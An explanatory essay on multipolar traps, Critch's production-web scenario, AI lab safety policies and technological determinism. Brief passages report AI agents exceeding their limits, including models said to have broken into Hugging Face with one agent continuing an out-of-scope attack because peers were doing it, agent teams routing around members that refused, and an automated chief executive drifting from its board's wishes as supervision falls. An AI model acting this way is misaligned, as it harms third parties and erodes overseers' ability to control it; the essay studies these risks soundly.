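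If *k* of the other nine train, this firm gets 2*k* − 8 by training and 2*k* by abstaining. It always gets 8 more by abstaining, so no firm trains and each gets 0, although each would get 10 if all ten trained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess.

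Promises do not help here, because a firm that fully believes the other nine will train still gains 8 by breaking its word. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine of more than 8 for not training.

Repetition can also change the incentives. If the firms decide every year, and each trains only as long as all the others have done so, a firm that stops gets 18 once and then nothing, compared with 10 every year if it continues. Training is then worthwhile for any firm that values next year's income at least 44% as much as this year's. But this depends on the others noticing quickly. If they took fifteen years to find out, the firm would collect 18 fifteen times, and training would be worthwhile only if the firm valued each year's income at least about 95% as much as the previous year's.

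Changing one assumption turns the example into an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. Each firm now gets 20 if all ten train and nothing otherwise, perhaps because they share a school that closes if any of them withdraws. Training still costs 10. If the other nine train, a firm nets 10 by training and 0 by staying out, so it trains. If any of the others stays out, a firm that trains loses 10. "All train" and "none trains" are therefore both equilibria.

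In the assurance game no firm wants to cheat, so nobody has to police the firms once they trust one another. But each firm will train only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will train is above one half. If it judges each of them separately, it has to be about 93% sure of each one. Open accounts would help, as would a contract that takes effect once all ten firms have signed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same contract works only if someone enforces it. An official who mistakes that game for an assurance game may collect ten pledges that nobody keeps. The opposite mistake is less serious, because a fine above 10 would make training the best choice in both games. A regulator that cannot tell which game it faces can therefore use enforcement, but competitors with no authority above them do not have that option.

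The single-actor test also gives different results in the two games when everybody trains. One firm that stops then removes a tenth of the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma and all of it in the assurance game. If nobody trains, one firm that starts achieves little in either game.

### Alexander's essay

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised the term "multipolar trap". In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) uses the name Moloch for whatever keeps people in a system that all of them hate. The name comes from a god to whom people sacrifice their children in the Bible, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" blames Moloch for the miseries of industrial civilisation.

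The essay has ten main examples, including arms races, countries that cut taxes to attract each other's businesses, and cancer cells that multiply until they kill the body. Another describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters the waste, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each earns $700, but a farmer who switches his off earns $999 while the others drop to $699. The others copy him, and the lake fills with waste. The payoffs have the same form as in the first version of the trainee case.

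Alexander also imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses, or who fails to punish a refusal. Everyone hates the rules but obeys for fear of the others. But nobody gains by obeying once the others have stopped, so the citizens need only a way to stop together. Alexander uses "Moloch" for both this country and the lake, although the farmers on the lake would need a penalty or some other lasting change in their incentives.

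Alexander argues that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Once all the remaining competitors have given it up, the advantage is gone too. The process then repeats with the next value, until they have given up everything that does not help them compete.

Alexander names four things that limit multipolar traps. When resources are plentiful, competitors can keep habits that do not help them win. Physical limits also protect people, since even a ruthless slave owner has to feed his slaves if he wants them to work. Firms compete for customers and politicians for voters, partly by giving people what they value. And people can coordinate through governments, treaties or customs. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, for instance by replacing workers who need food and sleep, but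 it might strengthen or weaken coordination.

### Bostrom's many powers and Yudkowsky's stuck systems

Alexander drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which contrasts two outcomes of developing machines far more capable than people. In a singleton, one agency makes the highest-level decisions for the world. In a multipolar outcome, power stays divided. Digital workers can then multiply as fast as someone can build computers for them, so wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, and people without property cannot live on what they earn. Competition may favour minds that never rest or play, and perhaps minds with no experiences at all, which in Bostrom's extreme case leaves a highly advanced economy that benefits nobody.

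Bostrom's argument is narrower than Alexander's because it concerns one possible future and depends on workers that can be copied cheaply. Bostrom is also less certain that the competition would last, because he thinks a singleton might still emerge from a multipolar world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up Alexander's theme in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which asks when an outsider should expect to do better than established institutions. He gives three reasons why a system may leave an obvious improvement unmade. The people who decide may gain nothing from it, they may be unable to tell who has reliable information, or the system may be broken in several places at once, so that no single change helps. Academic journals are an example of the third. Researchers publish in prestigious journals because employers look there, and employers look there because the best researchers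 publish there. They could all move to a better journal together, but whoever moves first is worse off, much as in the assurance game.

The other two reasons apply even without competition. A manager who ignores a cheap improvement because someone else would get the benefit is not in a multipolar trap, and agreements between rivals would not help.

### Commons that their users governed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. They face the same problem as the fish farmers, since each gains by taking a little more. Many economists had concluded that only the state or a private owner could keep shared resources from ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had maintained theirs for centuries without either. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many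 cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine.

Ostrom found that such arrangements tended to last under these conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource, and the rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- The people who monitor are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences.
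- Users can settle disputes cheaply, and the government lets them organise.
- Large systems have several levels of organisation.

She also described failures, such as the overfished waters off Bodrum in Turkey, where most of these conditions were missing. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the conditions.

These villagers changed the payoffs themselves rather than waiting for everyone to become trustworthy, so people in a prisoner's dilemma may need enforcement but can sometimes provide it themselves. Alexander lists coordination among the things that hold competition back, but this example suggests that it is more common than his essay's tone implies. It is unclear how far the lesson extends to AI. AI developers are few and know one another well, which helps, but a company cannot see its rivals' training runs the way Törbel's official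 could count cows. Penalties that start small are also of little use if the first offence does irreversible damage.

### Industries that competed on safety

The values that a competition rewards can change. In 1997 the consumer programme Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings for new cars, which let buyers compare their safety. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months. Carmakers were slower to protect pedestrians, who do not choose the car that hits them. In 2009 the programme made pedestrian safety part of each car's overall rating.

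Industries have also policed themselves, with mixed results. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Another serious accident at any plant could have shut them all down, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Each operator therefore had a reason to want every plant to be safe, and a federal regulator backed the inspectors. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme initially had no real penalties, and King and Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

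The post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how competition between automated companies might end in extinction, but it likewise accepts that there have been races to the top and that competition works differently in different industries. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, believes his company has started such a race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that almost every time, those companies soon became more interested in the practice.

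Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled staff are scarce. It should work best for inexpensive practices that recruits and customers can see. Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are in the pedestrians' position.

### A villain, a counsel of despair or a king

Naming an equilibrium after a demon may mislead people, because an equilibrium has no intentions. Alexander anticipated this complaint and answered that nobody thinks a demon is responsible, and that imagining one makes it more obvious that no one is in charge. That defence is fair, but a more practical problem is that the name doesn't distinguish traps caused by a lack of trust from those caused by a lack of enforcement.

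The image may also encourage fatalism. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* finds the essay too pessimistic and suggests that niceness would win if people were only 95% selfish rather than 100%. The trainee payoffs show that so little concern for others is enough only when doing the right thing requires little sacrifice. A firm that trains loses 8 and gives the other nine firms 18 in total. If being 95% selfish means valuing other people's gains at a twentieth of one's own, the firm values those gains at only 0.9 and still won't train. To train, it would have to value them at more than 44% of its own.

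As Freese (2026) argues in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, the fatalistic claim that "somebody else will do it anyway" is a poor argument against rules, because rules exist for exactly those cases in which anyone who behaved responsibly alone would lose out to competitors. Markets already run on rules that people made. Such rules work within a country, but they are harder to achieve between states.

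Alexander's remedy in 2014 was a "Gardener", a power over everything that would protect human values from competition, and he hoped a superintelligent AI could be one. Critics may well see this as an argument for a single ruler. A partial reply is that Bostrom's singleton need not be a ruler, since a treaty that all states could enforce would also count. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as now preferring a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

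His third, more contentious choice is for those companies to stay as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects by using Alexander's own distinction between weapons that favour whoever is right and weapons that work equally well for anyone. Every side can race ahead on the grounds that it is the good side, and if several do, the contest to become the gardener is a multipolar trap too.

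### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy is an example of a developer making its caution depend on others. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised safeguards strong enough to keep the risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans it would carry out regardless and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

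Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In an appendix, Anthropic makes two promises about very capable models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

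A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game differ in what a company would do if all its rivals were careful. It would take advantage of them in a prisoner's dilemma and join them in an assurance game. Anthropic promises to join them, so on its own description it is in an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma because no laboratory can slow down alone without losing out. But that is true in both games, since a firm that trains alone loses 8 in one and 10 in the other.

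However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same promise in the hope that others would act on it. What companies do is better evidence than what they promise, and it varies with how much a measure costs. Companies don't need an agreement to take the less costly measures. Anthropic (2026), for example, reports that it introduced stricter protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost.

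A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not pause alone. But in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). OpenAI's pause was short and partial, and it may have been in the company's own interest after such a public failure. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would keep to a year-long slowdown that all its rivals had joined.

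OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also has a clause about rivals, but it works in the other direction. It starts from strong safeguards and allows the company to relax them if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the minimum would still depend on the least careful company in the field.

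Anthropic's promise to match its rivals may never take effect, even if every developer would prefer to be careful, because it requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information. The ten firms faced the same problem, since each had to be 93% sure of each of the others. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a suitable remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggesting that outside evaluators get the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Their reports might be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to penalise any violations they found.

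A laboratory can also build trust by pausing first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one laboratory stop its capabilities work and resume if the others do not follow. Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies seldom do. A direct agreement would be clearer, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might forbid it.

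The developers may also have different preferences. If nine would be careful if everyone else were, but the tenth would race regardless, assurances among the nine cannot produce the result they want. Enforcement would then be needed only against the tenth. If that company is in another country, there may be no regulator who can act against it, which is why Amodei's plan ends with an attempt to reach an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments.

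## Robust agent-agnostic processes

Stopping the tenth company helps only if no newcomer starts racing once regulators have acted. Otherwise, the race continues. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for processes like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Such a process continues when something disturbs it, and it does not depend on which agents carry out which steps.

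Critch's first example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler tries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because people move between the front, where they tend to choose the route, and the back, where they tend to follow. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant may be easier than persuading one member to skip it alone.

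A robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from the process's course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In the walking group, the loop is each person's wish to stay with the others. Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". One commenter thought so, because in everyday speech "robust" means hard to change and "resilient" means able to recover after a change.

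### The production web

In Critch's main story, competing companies sell software that advises managers and soon does most of the managers' work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. In time these firms can produce everything they need without outside help. Critch calls their network the production web.

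Goods become so cheap that it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

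Critch then changes who does what:

| Version | What firms automate first | Who handles payments | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | The companies, in digital currencies, because banks are too slow | Fail to follow deals that leave no paper trail |
| Engineering first | Programming | The companies, in digital currencies | Fail to follow the deals |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks that have automated themselves | Demand detailed reports, but relax the rules to attract companies |
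| Flash economy | Deal-making | Software organisations, in a new digital currency | React too slowly, because the results look so good |

In the flash economy, automated factories start to cover the Earth after about a year, and the other versions take longer. In all four, competitive pressure to produce acts as the control loop. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes, and a country with strict rules loses business until it relaxes them.

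Telling the story four ways makes the claim clearer but is not evidence for it, because Critch chose what changes in each version and how each one ends. A commenter who admired the post objected that its firms always adopt the most efficient method available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. The strength of the control loop depends on how much firms lose by holding out.

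### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offers two explanations of the outcome. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity; each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalising or killing people. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure led to processes that first excluded people from control and then eliminated them. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and make firms cooperate more.

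Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. He thinks both remedies are probably necessary, but concedes that more work is needed to establish how much pressure is tolerable.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" more precisely in a comment posted as tkgilbert. He wrote that in these cases roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. An analyst should therefore look at the whole market, including whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Gilbert thinks the most likely failures are market failures, which may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

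The same event can be both an accident and a robust agent-agnostic process. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. Everyone dies in both versions of the scenario, one in which the system retaliates automatically and one in which it misleads human officers who have orders to retaliate.

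The malfunction makes the war an accident, and more reliable sensors would make it less likely. But the process of deterring threats with threats would continue, whether officers or machines gave the order. If each country has a 1% chance of a false alarm every year and one of them builds a perfect system, the yearly risk of war falls from about 2% to 1%. A single actor can therefore halve the risk, so the flash war does not clearly pass the single-actor test, although its background process is robust. If both countries gave up the threat of annihilation, a false alarm would be far less dangerous.

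### Telling it apart from a multipolar trap

Unlike a multipolar trap, which is defined by its payoffs, a robust agent-agnostic process is defined by how it responds to change. The people walking to dinner form such a process but face no dilemma, since they all want dinner and nobody would gain by leaving. Critch also stresses that such processes can be good, and points to organisations with outstanding safety records, whose routines keep them working. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the routines continue even though the crew changes constantly.

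A multipolar trap can also depend on the particular people in it. Suppose two brothers spend their whole inheritance suing each other, because each would lose everything if he alone dropped the case. They are trapped, but the lawsuits might end if a more forgiving cousin inherited one brother's share. Critch counts Alexander's essay on Moloch among the earlier work on the subject, but Alexander does not sort his examples by whether the trap would survive a change of participants.

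Critch gives no formal test, but the definition suggests three steps:

1. Replace one agent with another who would have the same role and incentives.
2. Change the order of the steps, or who takes which step.
3. Disturb one participant for a while, and see whether the others carry on and whether anything brings that participant back.

The ten firms that stopped training beginners pass all three tests, at least when their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. New directors at any firm would face the same costs and make the same choice. It doesn't matter which firm buys the AI model first. A firm that resumed training alone would lose 8 a year. This loss is the control loop, since it would force a firm with savings of 24 to stop after three years.

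The third step is stricter than the single-actor test. In the example of the ten thousand workshops, one owner who took on a beginner again would not noticeably change the shortage, so the harm is structural by the single-actor test. But if training one beginner cost the owner very little, nothing would push the owner to stop, and the shortage would persist without a loop to maintain it.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a leak that fails the test for a robust agent-agnostic process. A social media company generates a large collection of artificial hate speech to train a filter, someone accidentally leaks it, and people who want to spread hatred start using it. Another company in the same position might well have kept the files safe. If the company had deleted them as soon as the filter worked, there would have been nothing left to leak, and no pressure would have led anyone to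 recreate them. The leak would pass the test if every large platform kept such a collection and saved money on security, because one of the collections would probably leak sooner or later.

The result also depends on the size of the disturbance. The ten firms' process survives if one firm changes its mind, but it would not survive a fine of more than 8 for failing to train. Anyone who calls a process robust therefore has to say which disturbances it can survive.

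### Where would the harm enter?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He asked why any company would maximise production for its own sake if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that a company with loyal AI could automate fully, trade within the web and grow as fast as the rest, and still provide its owners with food or clean water when they needed it. Christiano accepted that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, but he did not see why it would stop the proceeds from reaching people.

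Critch might answer that firms that spend anything on people lose out to firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too slow to matter. He estimated that if one owner saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, that owner's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Under the simplest assumption, that the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the owner becomes about 6,900 times richer and their share falls by only 31%, which helps Christiano's case. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take much less than 5% of an economy that large. Christiano added that taxes already move more than this from high savers to low savers, and that war redistributes wealth much faster.

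Another critic, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the AI systems in the stories were simply misaligned with their owners. Critch asked whether she inferred this from any particular decision or only from the bad ending. Großmann later warned against inferring misalignment from a bad ending alone. But the critics had evidence beyond the ending, because the post describes companies that do not benefit their owners and whose true objectives nobody can read.

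In Critch's main reply, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its company's board of directors and adjusts to the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this because rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies stop, but they reach no agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. The harm comes from a series of decisions to supervise less, each of which makes sense for the company that makes it.

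Christiano answered that this system was misaligned all along. He saw it as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because it keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. He argued that a loyal chief executive would not need frequent meetings to keep it from actions that would kill the board. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. A system that makes each decision correctly with probability 0.9999 will almost certainly make at least one mistake in a million independent decisions.

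Critch and Christiano came closer to agreeing than this suggests. Critch was willing to call the firms in the production web story misaligned, and Christiano agreed that loyal AI systems are not automatically good at bargaining with one another. The machines that kill their owners in the story are therefore not perfectly loyal, and in Critch's account, competition mainly explains why the owners would accept them.

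Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought the story needed both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and would be implausible if either were much less severe. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of the catastrophe each failure caused, just as it makes little sense to ask this about the operator and the disabled brakes in the Uber crash. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on alignment. Critch wanted more of them to work on cooperation, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to build systems that do what the companies want.

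Smaller harms can happen even when AI does exactly what its owners want, as it did for the ten firms that lost their experts. Christiano's objection is much stronger for extinction, which would kill the owners too. They would have an overwhelming reason to stop, and loyal AI would presumably tell them so. Another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of the danger in time, and that a handful of major powers could then force a slowdown.

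Honest advisers can still be wrong. One participant described a flash war in which both sides' systems sincerely believed that their threats would keep the peace. The commenter who trusted honest advisers replied that systems capable enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that risk. Critch remained more worried, and put the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control of their technology at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover of the world by a single power.

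### A taxonomy based on accountability

Two years later, Critch and Stuart Russell, also of Berkeley, built a decision tree for harms to society from AI. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If so, further questions about what the creators expected and intended lead to five other types: effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

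The tree covers every case because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case proves little, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do the same. They chose to sort by accountability because it may show where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

Their real-life example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. Prompt intervention can therefore reverse a harm that has no accountable creator, so Type 1 is broader than Critch's earlier concept.

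They also imagine a free algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people with high scores can't get jobs, and some of them steal to live. The police use it too, and each arrest raises the scores of similar people. This feedback makes the original error grow, whereas the feedback in the walking group brings people back to a fixed course. Replacing one employer or one police force would change little.

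The production web reappears under Type 1, but the companies' goals are now a mixture of profitability, size, market share and status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This gives Christiano's question a more definite answer. The harm begins when software copies what leaders did to win, which may differ from what owners or anyone else would want from the company. Competition then spreads the copies. This answer still relies on misalignment, but makes its origin easier to see.

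Critch and Russell call for rules on algorithms like those on food and medicines, and for institutions that can observe how computer systems interact worldwide. These institutions would also check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated economy, which no single company's audit could reveal.

The tree fits the ten firms less well. If one developer made the model they all bought, a unified group is accountable for creating the technology, so the first question rules out Type 1. The case would probably end up under "worse than expected". Yet the developer did not decide that the firms should stop training, and a rival's model would have had the same effect. Critch and Russell mention responsibility for a technology's use as well as its creation when they describe Type 1, but the first question covers only creation.

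### Attempts to formalise and measure such processes

Several recent economic models contain parts of Critch's idea under other names. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates a task saves money, but the workers it replaces buy less from every firm. Suppose automating a task saves the firm 3 and costs all firms together 6 in lost sales. A single firm serving the whole market would not automate it. If ten equal firms share the market, each loses only 0.6 in sales from its own decision to automate, so it automates regardless of what the others do.

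The gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group grows with the number of competitors. Gilbert's remedy of breaking up large AI firms might therefore add to the pressure that drives automation. However, the model cannot show that the process is agent-agnostic, because it assumes that all firms are alike.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) writes the control loop as an equation. A worker or firm with output *y*, in an economy where average output is *ȳ*, receives

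*y* − *χ* × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*),

where *χ* is the strength of competitive pressure. If *χ* is 2, someone who falls 3 below the average loses a further 6. In the model's equilibrium everyone produces the average amount, so nobody ever pays this penalty, but the threat of it still leads them all to rely on AI more than is good for them collectively. A researcher who looked for the loop by counting firms that had suffered for holding out might find none.

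Critch's banks either automate themselves or lose their business to automated rivals, and *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds similar alternatives in a model of firms that can employ both people and AI. In one case, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers. In the other, firms staffed by people survive until AI production becomes cheaper, and then the industry suddenly replaces them. The result for workers may be the same in the end, but treating the two routes as one process ignores that a government would have much more warning of a gradual decline.

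Other researchers test whether a group of agents behaves well when each member does. *EAIR* (2026) checks whether a rule for a whole workflow still holds when each agent stays within its own limits. For example, if a company caps compensation at $100 per customer and lets each of two AI agents pay up to $60, the agents can together pay one customer $120 without either exceeding its limit. This approach precisely describes a harm that no single agent's records would reveal, but the harm involves no loop that would restore the overpayment after someone corrected it.

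*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Christiano's question. The researchers gave 12 business tasks both to single AI agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. Ten tasks involved writing consulting proposals for situations in which US regulators had taken action against real companies, and two involved producing software. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well proposals followed the developer's published principles.

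With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

When some agents in a team declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents who were still cooperating. The team usually finished the proposal anyway, which resembles the third step of the test. Changing which agents could contact one another also made little difference to the scores. The process was robust in both respects, although the loop here was a shared assignment rather than competition.

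In Shen and colleagues' study, teams of agents served their clients' business goals better than single agents did, and the people at risk were others, such as borrowers or patients. The study therefore does not show that loyal AI harms its owners. It does support the claim, which Großmann also makes, that a group can behave worse than its members would alone. However, the result concerns cooperation within one organisation, while Critch's story requires the same thing to happen between rival companies.

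Großmann also quotes an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The investigation, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This is suggestive, but the agents may have been copies of the same model, so it is little evidence of what would happen if someone replaced one of them with a different kind of agent.

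*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observed in 2025 that developers still tested their systems in isolation. A more direct test of Critch's concept would put companies run by different AI models into a simulated market, make one company restore human supervision for a time, and record whether competition led it to drop that supervision again.

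## Does technology drive itself?

A company that drops human supervision because its rivals have done so is making a choice, though perhaps not a free one. Social theorists argued about such choices long before AI. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several held that technology had escaped human control, and a later generation replied that people decide at every step. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published an answer to this dispute that anticipates much of the structural perspective he and Zwetsloot proposed in 2019.

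### Technique and its goals

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of the best-known accounts of technology out of control in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He focuses less on machines than on "technique", his term for every method that people have reasoned out and made as efficient as they can. Examples include assembly lines, standardized exams and advertising campaigns.

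Ellul thought that the choice between methods had become automatic. Once people can measure which method is most efficient, anyone who prefers another looks irrational, so in practice nobody decides. He also thought that technique grows by itself, a process he called self-augmentation. Thousands of specialists each make small improvements without a common plan. Methods from one field prove useful in another, and the problems that technique causes require more technique, as traffic jams require traffic signals. Ellul concluded that this growth accelerates and that a civilisation cannot reverse it.

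But "most efficient" means little until someone says what the method is for. A bus is better than a car for moving a crowd, but not for getting one person home at midnight. If people still set the goals, they have a good deal of choice.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose a school wants its pupils to argue well, and buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests. The machine can't mark an argument, so teachers begin to teach what it can mark. After some years the school takes high scores to be the purpose of education, though nobody decided to give up argument. Winner saw the same thing in large organisations, which look for missions that suit the equipment and staff they already have. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book,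 finds similar ideas in Ellul and in the sociologist Robert Merton.

In Winner's other idea, technological drift, a new technology has consequences that nobody foresaw, people respond with more technology, and that has unforeseen consequences too. Society ends up somewhere no one intended, even though people chose each step and their goals did not have to change.

### Three claims called determinism

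Writers use "technological determinism" for at least three claims:

- **Technology follows a fixed path.** Inventions come in a certain order, whoever makes them.
- **Technology fixes social outcomes.** Any society that adopts a given technology ends up with much the same institutions or way of life.
- **Nobody steers.** People make choices, but no one chooses the overall direction.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Nuclear power could hardly have come before coal power, which supports the first claim. But France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Austria built one at Zwentendorf and never switched it on because voters rejected it in 1978. The straight boulevards of nineteenth-century Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. To the extent that the government built them for that purpose, it was deliberately using technology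 to shape society. If Winner is right about drift, technology has no fixed path even though nobody steers it.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) rejects "naive" determinism, which combines the first two claims, that technology develops by an internal logic and that it then moulds society to fit. He also rejects the opposite view, that technical things do not matter once someone has identified the powerful people behind them.

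### How the bicycle got its shape

Social constructivists study how people settle on one design among several. The founding example is the bicycle, in Pinch and Bijker (1984), *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a huge front wheel with the rider sitting on top. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups who saw it differently, including its producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The danger was part of the appeal for some young men but put other people off riding. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". The disagreement ends in "closure", when the groups that matter come to regard one design as the bicycle.

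The air-filled tyre shows how closure can come about. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. The course notes *The Social Construction* recount that few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. Racers wanted it once it proved faster. By about 1898 cyclists took the low frame and air tyres for granted.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected similar studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In one of them, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why American refrigerators hum. Gas refrigerators had no motor and ran silently, but General Electric and other big electrical companies had far more money to develop and advertise electric ones.

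These cases are evidence against a fixed path, but they also suggest that some groups have much more say than others. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, therefore want to add structure to the constructivist method, using ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations. Even the air tyre partly supports the view that technology drives itself, because once some racers rode faster on it, the rest had to adopt it or lose.

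### Dafoe's mechanism

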